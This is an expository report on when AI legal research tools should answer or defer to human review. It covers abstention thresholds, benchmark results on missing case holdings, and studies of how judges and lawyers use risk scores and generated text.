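A single confidence figure can combine two kinds of doubt. Suppose a tool gives a 50% chance that a court will enforce a lease clause. It may have found every relevant decision, and they may be evenly split. Or it may have searched one incomplete database and missed the ruling that settles the matter. A lawyer should prepare for both outcomes if the decisions are split, but search again if the tool's search was incomplete.

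*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of AI reliability, divides doubt into "epistemic", which more information can reduce, and "aleatoric", which it cannot. The distinction is less clear in law than in the survey's example of a fair coin, because a new ruling can settle a question that no research could have settled the day before. But a developer can still use it to test a tool, by adding databases, later decisions or full opinions in place of summaries and checking whether the tool's answer or confidence changes. If either changes, at least part of the doubt came from the search. If neither does, the law may be unsettled, or the tool may be repeating the same mistake.

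Unstable answers are poor evidence that the law is unsettled. If instability came mainly from the difficulty of the question, different models should give unstable answers to the same questions. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, all three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, about twice the number expected by chance, and their stability scores were only weakly correlated. Most of the instability therefore seems to have been specific to each model, although all 500 questions were hard, which would weaken any link between instability and difficulty.

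A tool should keep its estimate of how a court would rule separate from its estimate of whether it has found the relevant law. It could report, for example, that two appeals courts disagree and that its search covered all the federal appeals courts up to a given date. Evaluators can test whether a tool finds the relevant law by asking questions with known authorities and counting how many of those authorities it finds. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a set of 413 research questions, marks those that involve multiple or conflicting authorities and those that depend on whether a rule is still good law. Reporting calibration separately for each group would show whether a tool's confidence falls when authorities conflict, or only when it has failed to find them.

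## Deciding when to answer and when to send a question for review

Someone has to choose how high a tool's confidence figure must be before the tool gives its answer. The choice is a trade-off between letting a wrong citation reach a court, which can end in a sanction, and wasting a person's time on checking an item that the tool had right.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an unnecessary review counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong citation as a loss of k, so that k = 5 means a wrong citation is as bad as five unnecessary reviews. If the tool gives an answer that is right with probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p) × k.

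The expected cost of a review depends on which reviews count as a cost. If the answer was wrong, a person would have had to find the right authority anyway, so one can say that the review cost nothing extra. A review then costs 1 only when the answer was right, which makes its expected cost p. The tool should answer when (1 − p) × k < p, which rearranges to:

p > k / (k + 1)

A firm that pays its reviewers by the hour may prefer to count every review the same, whatever the reviewer finds. Then a review always costs 1, and the tool should answer when (1 − p) × k < 1, or:

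p > 1 − 1/k

| k | Answer above this confidence if only unnecessary reviews cost something | Answer above this confidence if every review costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0%, so the tool always answers |
| 5 | 83.3% | 80% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 90% |

Under either rule, a tool that is 85% sure a late filing is fatal to a claim should answer at k = 5 and send the question to a person at k = 10. The rules' cut-offs are only 3.3 percentage points apart at k = 5 and less than one point apart at k = 10, so for anyone who thinks wrong citations are much worse than wasted reviews, the choice of k matters more than the choice of rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of whether language models follow stated scoring rules, credits Chow with showing in 1970 that a cut-off of this kind is optimal.

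Both formulas assume that p is calibrated. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a test of decision models inside software agents, shows how badly a threshold can work when p is not calibrated. Vega-27B had an average confidence of 51% and was right 78% of the time. Probabilities read from Google's Gemma averaged 98%, but it was right only 79% of the time. A threshold of 83% would probably send most of Vega's answers to a person and almost none of Gemma's, although the two are about equally accurate.

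A developer can correct the confidence figures before applying a cut-off, or find the cut-off by trial on questions with known answers. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide, tried the first method with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Answering everything gave an average penalty of 0.306 per question. With a single cut-off, correcting the figures first lowered the penalty by at most 0.028 compared with leaving them uncorrected, a modest gain that takes little effort.

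The second method needs questions from the tool's own workload. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a cheap decision model's answers when its confidence was high and sent the remaining cases to GPT-6. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy on three sets of general questions, they had to send it 0%, 11% and 90% of the cases. A threshold tuned on contract clauses might therefore be useless for bail orders. Li and colleagues also found that about 100 labelled examples can be enough to choose a threshold if the developer leaves a margin for sampling error. The margin reduced how often the chosen threshold lost more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5% of the time.

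Writing the threshold into the prompt is much less reliable than enforcing it in software. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions, even though its instructions set the threshold for answering at only 10% confidence.

### What models do when the right holding is missing

TypeSafe, which released Jev in September 2026, calls decision models "System One" models, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. In the announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) wrote that Jev "can't" hallucinate. That's true in the sense that a model that writes no text can't invent a case name, but it can still choose the wrong item from a list. Demir tested how often this happens when none of the items is right.

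The test uses CaseHOLD, a set of questions made from US court opinions. Each question blanks out the bracketed note that states what a cited case held and offers five holdings, the original and four similarly worded ones from other citations. Demir used all 5,314 test questions and added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions (31%), Demir replaced the correct holding with the most similar one available from another question, making "none" the correct answer. The other 3,644 questions kept the correct holding.

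In one altered question, a court cited *In re Bernal* when it declined to introduce a remedy that looked fairer in hindsight. The replacement holding concerned claims and remedies pursued too late. It sounds relevant because it mentions remedies, and all six text-generating models chose it, while three of the four decision models answered "none".

The wrong-pick rate is the share of the 1,670 altered questions on which a model still chose a holding. The false-abstention rate is the share of the 3,644 unaltered questions on which it answered "none". The last column below combines the altered and unaltered questions. It can be calculated from Demir's accuracy figures because every error in this test is either a false abstention or a wrong citation.

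| Model | Kind | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate | Wrong citations, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18% |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 20% |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | 37.8% | 4.2% | 19% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Text | 61.6% | 7.0% | 34% |
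| Mistral Small | Text | 65.1% | 7.7% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Text | 67.1% | 2.8% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text | 81.1% | 2.6% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48% |

The text-generating models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the cases where no holding on the list was right. Jev did so least often, in 30.1% of those cases, but it also declined to choose in 26.2% of the cases where the right holding was on the list.

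Jev's caution prevented fewer wrong citations than its wrong-pick rate suggests. When the correct holding was listed, Jev chose a different one about 13% of the time and Gemini about 10%. Over the whole test, the two therefore had nearly the same share of wrong citations, but Jev caused about six times as many unnecessary reviews. The right authority was missing in 31% of questions. Jev would compare better with Gemini if that share were higher, and worse if it were lower. Nobody seems to know the true share in legal research, so it makes sense to ask a supplier for both rates.

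An advantage of decision models is that users can adjust the threshold for abstaining. By default, pplx-decider wrongly picked a holding in 56.5% of the altered questions. If a user lowers the probability of "none" required for it to abstain until it falsely abstains as often as Gemini does (4.2%), its wrong-pick rate drops to 42.3%. That is still slightly worse than Gemini's rate, but pplx-decider costs about 1/55 as much per question. The text-generating models gave only an answer in the main test, so they had no threshold to adjust.

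In a pilot, Demir did ask one of them, GPT-6 Luna, for a confidence figure on 1,000 of the questions. It picked a holding in 60% of the cases where none was correct, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 0.91. A wrong pick at 0.91 would pass all the thresholds calculated above for k = 5 and k = 10. The figures were still useful, because rejecting every answer below 0.90 brought wrong picks down to about the same level as a check by a decision model did. But knowing that 0.90 was a good cut-off required questions whose answers were already known.

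The study has several limits. Swapping in a similar holding creates only one kind of missing authority. In practice, the only case on point may have been overruled, come from another state or never have existed. The test covers one task, in English, on US case law, with one prompt for each kind of model. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that reordering the options made decision models miss questions they had previously answered correctly. *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev* (2026) found that models were inconsistent across different forms of the same question, including in when they abstained. A different layout might therefore have changed the rates in this study.

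The models may also have seen these opinions in training. Gemini picked the right holding 74.4% of the time when given only the citation, compared with 20% for guessing. But replacing the case names and citations with fictitious ones lowered the ten models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so they don't seem to depend on recognising the case.

The text-generating models were also small and cheap, and ran with little or no reasoning. Larger models may well do better, but more reasoning could make this problem worse. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 15,000 general questions, half of which had no proper answer. When GPT-5.6 Luna was set to reason at length, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 61% to 77%, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 79% to 63%.

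### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Demir also tried combining the models with an agreement rule, under which the tool gives Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider independently chose the same option, and sends every other question to a person. The extra model adds about 1% to the bill. These results come from 3,720 of the questions, the 70% that Demir had not used to tune other ways of combining the models.

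A policy's total cost is k times its wrong citations plus its unnecessary reviews. For every 100 questions, measured in unnecessary reviews, the arithmetic is:

| | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4 | 9.4 |
| Unnecessary reviews | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Total cost at k = 1 | 18.4 + 3.0 = 21.4 | 9.4 + 12.7 = 22.1 |
| Total cost at k = 5 | 92.0 + 3.0 = 95.0 | 47.0 + 12.7 = 59.7 |
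| Total cost at k = 10 | 184.0 + 3.0 = 187.0 | 94.0 + 12.7 = 106.7 |

Using the second model prevents 9.0 wrong citations but adds 9.7 unnecessary reviews. Anyone who thinks a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review (9.7 ÷ 9.0) should therefore prefer the agreement rule.

Demir counts a review only if the correct holding was on the list, so this calculation leaves out the questions that the tool rightly declined, which a person must also handle. The study doesn't report the total, but its other figures give a range. The correct holding was missing from the list for about 31 questions in every 100. At most 9.4 of those can have ended as wrong citations under the agreement rule, so between 22 and 31 went to a person. Adding the 12.7 unnecessary reviews gives between 35 and 44 questions in every 100 for review, compared with about 23 for Gemini alone.

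If every review costs the same, the break-even point rises to between k = 1.4 and k = 2.4. The agreement rule is still clearly better at k = 5, but a firm planning its staffing should expect to review more than a third of such questions, not the 12.7% that a reader might infer from the table.

Comparing the two models' answers also can't catch a mistake that both make, which is why 9.4 wrong citations in every 100 questions get through. Li and colleagues also found shared mistakes on a set of difficult general questions, where GPT-6 repeated 15 of Jev's 75 mistakes.

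Stricter combinations can remove most of the remaining errors. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models in Demir's test cut wrong citations to about 2% or less, but it sent more than half of the questions to review. At k = 1, a single cheap decision model did nearly as well as any combination.

### Who should choose k

Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research and treats 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations. A rough calculation shows why k is hard to estimate. If a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs 15 minutes to check a citation, each review costs $75. The median sum Vaquill found in US cases involving lawyers was $3,000. Dividing $3,000 by $75 gives a k of 40 if every wrong citation led to an order to pay that much, but k would be 4 if only one in ten did.

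That second figure shows a problem with letting users count only their own losses. A false authority that nobody notices doesn't harm the lawyer, but it may make the other side lose the case. The lawyer's own client can suffer too, as John Farris did.

Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should choose k, not its vendor, because the stakes differ between, say, a self-represented person drafting a first motion and a firm filing an appellate brief. This is mostly right, since the firm knows what the document is for and a vendor has a commercial reason to prefer a tool that seems to have an answer for everything. But many users will never change a default setting, so in practice the vendor often chooses k for them. A court that buys a tool for its clerks could set a minimum, and a firm could do the same for its junior lawyers.

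The appellate firm has a high k. The firm has a legal database and people trained to use it, so a review takes little effort, and a false citation in a brief can lead to a fine, a referral to the bar or the loss of a client.

The self-represented person's case is harder because both parts of the ratio k change. A wrong citation may defeat the person's claim, but a review might mean a day off work to visit a law library, or might not be possible at all. If review is more burdensome, k falls, and so does the confidence the formula requires before the tool answers. A tool that followed the formula mechanically would give its least reliable answers to the people least able to spot a mistake. It would be better to make review easier first, for example by passing the question to a court's self-help desk, and to lower the threshold only if that fails.

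Another reason for caution is that people without lawyers may leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter, as *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out. The paper cites a general test in which models silently assumed the missing details and answered 41.1% of the time. A tool's 90% confidence in its answer to the question as typed would mean little if the user had left out the date the landlord served notice. No confidence threshold can fix this, so the tool has to ask for the date.

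Using one k for a whole tool is also crude, because some errors do more harm than others. A wrong authority on whether an appeal is out of time can end a case, while one supporting a background remark may do little harm. Lei and colleagues set a separate value for the harm of failing on each question. AI judges compared four questions at a time and picked those where a failure would do the most and the least harm. A legal tool could start with a simpler method, such as a higher threshold for deadlines, jurisdiction and the standard of review than for everything else.

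### The cost of abstaining too often

A high threshold for answering can lead users to switch to a tool that always answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses the term "lost value" for abstentions on questions that the model would have got right. The formulas above include the time spent on those questions, but not the loss when a user gives up on the tool.

In Lei and colleagues' version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L, and declining an answerable question loses C, because the user must get help elsewhere. A model should answer when its probability of being right is at least (L − C) / (1 + L). If C is zero, this is the same as k/(k + 1) with k = L, and L = 10 gives a threshold of 91%. With C = 2, the value they mainly used, the threshold falls to 73%. How much declining inconveniences users can therefore matter as much as the choice between k = 5 and k = 10.

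People dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 general questions with prepared AI answers, some of them false. Participants were more satisfied with the false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a short reason for refusing, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, giving a reason made no significant difference.

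Yet participants' overall ratings of the AI did not differ significantly between the version that never refused and those that did. This is only slightly reassuring for developers, because nothing in the experiment depended on the answers and participants could not switch to another tool.

Professionals who need to cite sources may be more patient with refusals. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied a World Bank research tool that declines to answer when its library of reports can't support a response. Most of the 20 users interviewed welcomed this, and one called it half of the answer they were looking for. Another said that repeated refusals would make them turn to Google. Several wanted the tool to help them rephrase the question or suggest where else to look.

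Demir's test gives an idea of how many users a careful tool could lose before its benefit disappeared. At k = 5, the penalty per 100 questions is 59.7 for the agreement rule, 95.0 for Gemini alone and about 244 for GPT-4o-mini, the least cautious model in the test. If impatient users took roughly a fifth of questions to a tool as bad as GPT-4o-mini, the agreement rule would lose its advantage over Gemini. The share is about the same at k = 10. This estimate exaggerates the problem a little because it assumes that nobody would leave Gemini, but a firm should still watch whether its lawyers are quietly using something else.

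An AI tool that always answers can discourage users from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Having access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment. People with access answered correctly about one-third as often as those without it, and were almost twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors reduced the effect but did not remove it.

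A tool can lose fewer users at the same threshold by declining only the part it is unsure of. If it has found the statute but no case applying it, it can give the statute and send only the search for a case to a person. The answer must then leave out the declined part entirely. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tested models on the law of Taiwan and allowed them not to cite. Three of them then named an exact article in only about 5% of answers, but 85.7% of their remaining answers still referred to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". Such references are harder to check than a wrong article number, which a lawyer can look up in a minute, because checking a claim that rests on the whole Civil Code means doing the research from scratch.

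## How judges and lawyers respond to AI advice and warnings

Sending a doubtful AI answer to a person prevents an error only if that person can tell what is wrong with it. Most research on how people respond to machine advice in law concerns risk scores, which courts used long before software could draft briefs. Some of these studies observed judges, but many experiments used lay people or students, who may behave differently.

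### The warnings that Wisconsin requires

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged his sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using such scores at sentencing but required written warnings with them. The warnings cover, among other things, the company's secrecy about how it calculates scores and the possibility that a score, which reflects how groups of similar offenders behaved, may not fit the person in court.

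Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* with 878 lay people in the US who had jury experience. The test used fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend and how confident they felt. But the warnings did not change whether participants granted bail or make them better at identifying who would reoffend.

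Engel and Grgić-Hlača tried to improve the warnings by using plainer language, adding a statement that the program's predictions were not very accurate, and including more cases involving violent crime, but none of this made a real difference. A plausible reason is that bail is a yes-or-no decision, so lowering an estimate from 70% to 60% changes the decision only if the participant's threshold for releasing the defendant falls between the two.

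Decisions clearly changed only when participants received feedback on the cases, earned money for finding the truth and saw strong graphical warnings. These participants followed the advice less often, but they rejected it more when it was closer to the truth, which is arguably worse than no effect. COMPAS is right in slightly more than 65% of cases, so even someone who ignored it at random would discard about two correct predictions for every wrong one.

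Lay people may not defer much to this kind of advice. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The researchers then showed them a program's prediction, told them the program was right 68% of the time, and let them change their answer. Participants changed it in only 7% of cases, according to *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of research on risk scores in criminal courts. Participants followed the advice more when the researchers paid them to follow it, but not when the researchers paid them for correct predictions or told them after each case whether the defendant had reoffended.

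Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose lay people because judges differ in their experience with risk scores and in local attitudes to jail, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of the advice. That is a fair reason for a controlled comparison, but a court deciding whether to buy a tool needs to know how experienced judges would use it.

### Seeing the advice before or after deciding

Participants in the 2019 experiment committed to an answer before they saw the program's prediction, which may be why they so rarely changed it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this by varying the order. They recruited 150 lay people in Spain, who each judged the guilt of defendants in three cases, one each of homicide, threats and trespassing. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed to the same verdict, five of them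 clearly.

A supposed AI system gave participants wrong assessments. About half saw the assessment before giving their own judgment, and the rest saw it afterwards. The wrong advice lowered accuracy, particularly for people who saw it first. This is close to automation bias in the strict sense, because the witness statements on participants' screens contradicted the AI.

Agudo and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on pretrial risk, in which people were most accurate when they gave their own estimate before seeing the program's. Asking for a person's own view first therefore seems to reduce the influence of wrong advice. But the Wisconsin warnings failed to change bail decisions whether or not participants had decided beforehand.

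Their experiment copied the layout of RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Government officials see the rating first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials are not judges, but their low rate of disagreement is the clearest sign of heavy reliance on a score in real use.

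Officials' frequent agreement with RisCanvi is only a sign of over-reliance. If RisCanvi rates most prisoners as low risk and most of them don't reoffend, officials would be right to agree with it most of the time. The 18% figure describes only its high-risk ratings. To show over-reliance, researchers would need to know how often officials confirmed a high rating when the prisoner's file gave good reason to lower it.

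### The randomised trial in Dane County

The best evidence on real judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A fixed formula combines the scores with other information to recommend cash bail or a signature bond. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues had the court show the assessment to the judge in a random selection of cases. Their interim data cover 1,891 cases.

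The software also calculated a recommendation in the cases where the judge did not see one. This makes it possible to check how often the judge would have agreed anyway. The last three rows below come from dividing the published case counts:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
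| Imposed cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Imposed cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Imposed cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. In the trial's table, however, 69.9% is the rate of agreement when judges had not seen the recommendation. Showing it to them raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, a net change in about one case in 18. Most of the agreement would have happened without the tool, so the agreement rate is a poor measure of the tool's influence.

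To find out whether these changes improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at two kinds of error. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, which can be checked in court records. The other is requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, which nobody can observe directly. The random selection should make the unknown proportion of people who would have caused no trouble the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

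The difference was not statistically significant for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The tool recommended cash bail too often, in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Following every recommendation would therefore have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, at least for missed court dates and violent crimes, and the judge was often right to disagree.

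An average effect of zero can hide changes in opposite directions. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found some evidence that the scores led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool rated as risky.

### Whether judges are right to override

Overriding a score helps only if the judge has information that the software lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. The judge in Dane County similarly rejected 48% of recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond. The advice still had an effect in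 the mid-Atlantic city, where release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score at which the recommendation switched from release to detain.

A lenient judge will see more missed court dates than a strict one even if both are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They had no outcomes for people in jail, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so they could estimate the missing outcomes from judges who released nearly everyone below a given score.

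On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. The estimates are too imprecise to show which judges did better than the algorithm, so a court could not use them to decide whose overrides to trust.

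The better judges seemed to make good use of facts that the algorithm did not consider. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

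These results seem to conflict with Dane County, where the tool alone did worse than the judge. The tools, courts and tests all differed. The Dane County comparison counts every unnecessary cash bail as an error, which penalises a tool with a harsh cut-off. Holding the release rate constant removes that penalty and tests only whether the judge or the algorithm ranks defendants by risk more accurately. A tool could rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail far too often.

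Judges may also override a risk score because their goals differ from the one it was designed to serve. Virginia gave judges risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, hoping to divert low-risk offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for recommending diversion. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion.

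Overall incarceration for these offences did not fall, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of less reoffending. One reason was that the tool gave young people high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, while judges have traditionally treated youth as grounds for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but it rose by 4. Judges did not depart from the advice because they misunderstood it, so a clearer score would not have changed this. The scores also influenced judges less over time.

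When judges used their discretion, they were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence.

Scores can also change who takes the blame for a decision. Virginia used a separate score for sex offenders that could only justify longer sentences, yet their sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may protect a judge from criticism if the person reoffends. Albright, an economist who studied bail judges, found a much larger effect. Recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright similarly suggests that the recommendations may have made mistakes less damaging to the judge. These findings are evidence that judges don't simply ignore the tools.

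### What the 2026 review concludes

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They find it reassuring that the scores' influence fell in Virginia, because critics had expected judges to rely on such tools more over time.

That is a reasonable summary of the average effect of a few tools on American judges. The review was not an exhaustive search, as its authors acknowledge, and high-quality studies cover only a few tools in a few courts, mostly in the US. The review also leaves out research on generated documents, so it is not evidence that judges read AI drafts critically. In one earlier meta-analysis it discusses, more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias.

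None of these field studies isolates the cases in which the file contradicted the score, which would reveal automation bias. If a judge wrongly followed ten bad scores and wrongly rejected ten good ones, the overall rate of agreement would be the same as if the judge had made none of those 20 mistakes. The results from the mid-Atlantic city suggest that wrongly rejecting good advice is common, but they don't rule out that judges also wrongly follow bad advice.

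### An AI assistant for judges in Pakistan

The largest trial of generated text also used real judges. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It retrieves passages from about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups:

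| Access to JudgeGPT | Training | Judges | Average prompts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Six 90-minute lectures on using it in court work | 1,197 | About 212 |
| Yes | General course on technology and law | 180 | About 25 |
| No | The same general course | 182 | None |

Judges who had the tool and only the general course used it little. Those with targeted training sent more than eight times as many prompts.

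Court records listed the number of resolved cases for each district but not for each judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts. At the median level of exposure, about 20% of a district's judges had the tool and the targeted training. A district at that level resolved about 1,848 more cases in a year than one with no exposure, a difference equal to 6.3% of the average.

This result is promising but probably less certain than it sounds. If that 20% of judges produced the whole gain, each of them resolved roughly 30% more cases. Yet by week 40 they had sent an average of just over 200 prompts each, or about five a week, while a typical judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month. Each prompt would have to save a great deal of time to explain a gain that large. Trained judges also reported using more generative AI overall, which may account for some of the difference. Judges volunteered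 for the trial, so districts with high exposure may have differed in other ways, although they looked similar beforehand. The comparison also covers only one year after the training.

Appeals within the district courts fell by less than 1% at the median level of exposure, and the fall was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence of quality, but they will take years to appear.

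Mehmood and colleagues also used GPT to compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the trial. GPT rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for those without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers' combined verdicts matched GPT's 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. But GPT compared clarity, use of facts and legal reasoning, and an opinion could do well on all three while citing a case that does not support it.

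In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for an explanation of law, procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, they asked the tool to carry out something they had already settled, such as editing or formatting a text. In another fifth, they delegated substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order without much input from the judge. A rule that lets judges delegate drafting but not judgment would forbid at least some requests in this last group.

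The targeted training covered invented citations and warned that open-ended legal questions were especially risky. Judges who received it asked fewer such questions than those who took the general course, and more often used the tool to improve or summarise text. This is some of the best evidence that instruction can change how judges use AI. But the training involved nine hours of lectures and practical assignments, much more than a notice on a login page.

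The trial did not test whether judges noticed when JudgeGPT was wrong. The researchers did not plant errors in its answers or report how many false citations reached the judges' opinions. More resolved cases and steady appeal rates are consistent with careful checking, but also with errors that nobody found.

### Law students working with AI text

Two trials led from the University of Minnesota come closer to measuring errors, but they used law students instead of practising lawyers. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a legal research tool that uses retrieval), OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

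Students using o1-preview submitted some invented material, while those using Vincent submitted about as much of it as students with no AI. The Vincent result is encouraging for retrieval, but it depends on both how often the tool made something up and how often students caught it, so clean work could reflect careful students rather than a reliable tool.

In the second trial, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz tested whether relying on AI early stops people from understanding the material. According to the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, about a hundred senior law students first wrote a memo based on unfamiliar sources, some using AI and some not. All of them then took a closed-book test and applied the law to new facts without AI. Finally, they used AI to revise their analysis of the new facts.

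AI made the first memo about 50% to 70% better. It did not harm understanding, as the two groups averaged 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers on the closed-book test. Students who had used AI also did better when applying the law on their own. That advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo, so a better memo seems to have given these students a better grasp of the material.

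The revision went less well. The weakest memos gained nearly two points, while the strongest lost as many as eight. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas infers from this that students with good work accepted a smoother but poorer version from the AI. Fatigue may have contributed, since the students had already worked for nearly three hours and had only 20 minutes left.

Some of this pattern could arise by chance. A memo with an unusually high score probably owes part of it to luck, so its next version will tend to score lower whatever its author does, and a memo with an unusually low score will tend to improve. Everyone used AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group from which to estimate the size of this effect. The eight-point loss is also the largest reported, while the two-point gain is an average, so comparing them isn't fair.

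### Warnings about generated text

Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University study that tested warnings on students using ChatGPT for general academic tasks. The researchers told them that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students who received the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check ChatGPT's summaries. The warning about mathematics made no significant difference, and few students checked those answers.

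Some students said they trusted AI to do mathematics, and others said they had too little time to check. Both explanations are plausible for lawyers too. A lawyer who has seen a tool get a hundred citations right may give little weight to a warning about the next one, especially an hour before a deadline.

Still, the result for summaries is better than any result from the Wisconsin warnings. One difference is that a student who doubts a summary can check it against the source. A judge who learns that a score describes groups and not individuals has no obvious next step, because no source shows whether this defendant will reoffend. This may explain why the Wisconsin warnings changed how people felt about the score but not what they did, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

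Stronger incentives may help but are unlikely to be enough. Scientific American also describes experiments at the University of Pennsylvania in which people received cash for correct answers and feedback on each item. Both reduced how often participants accepted faulty AI answers, but neither stopped it. Lawyers face large penalties for false citations, but they usually get feedback months later, if at all.

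### Why judges reject scores but lawyers file unchecked text

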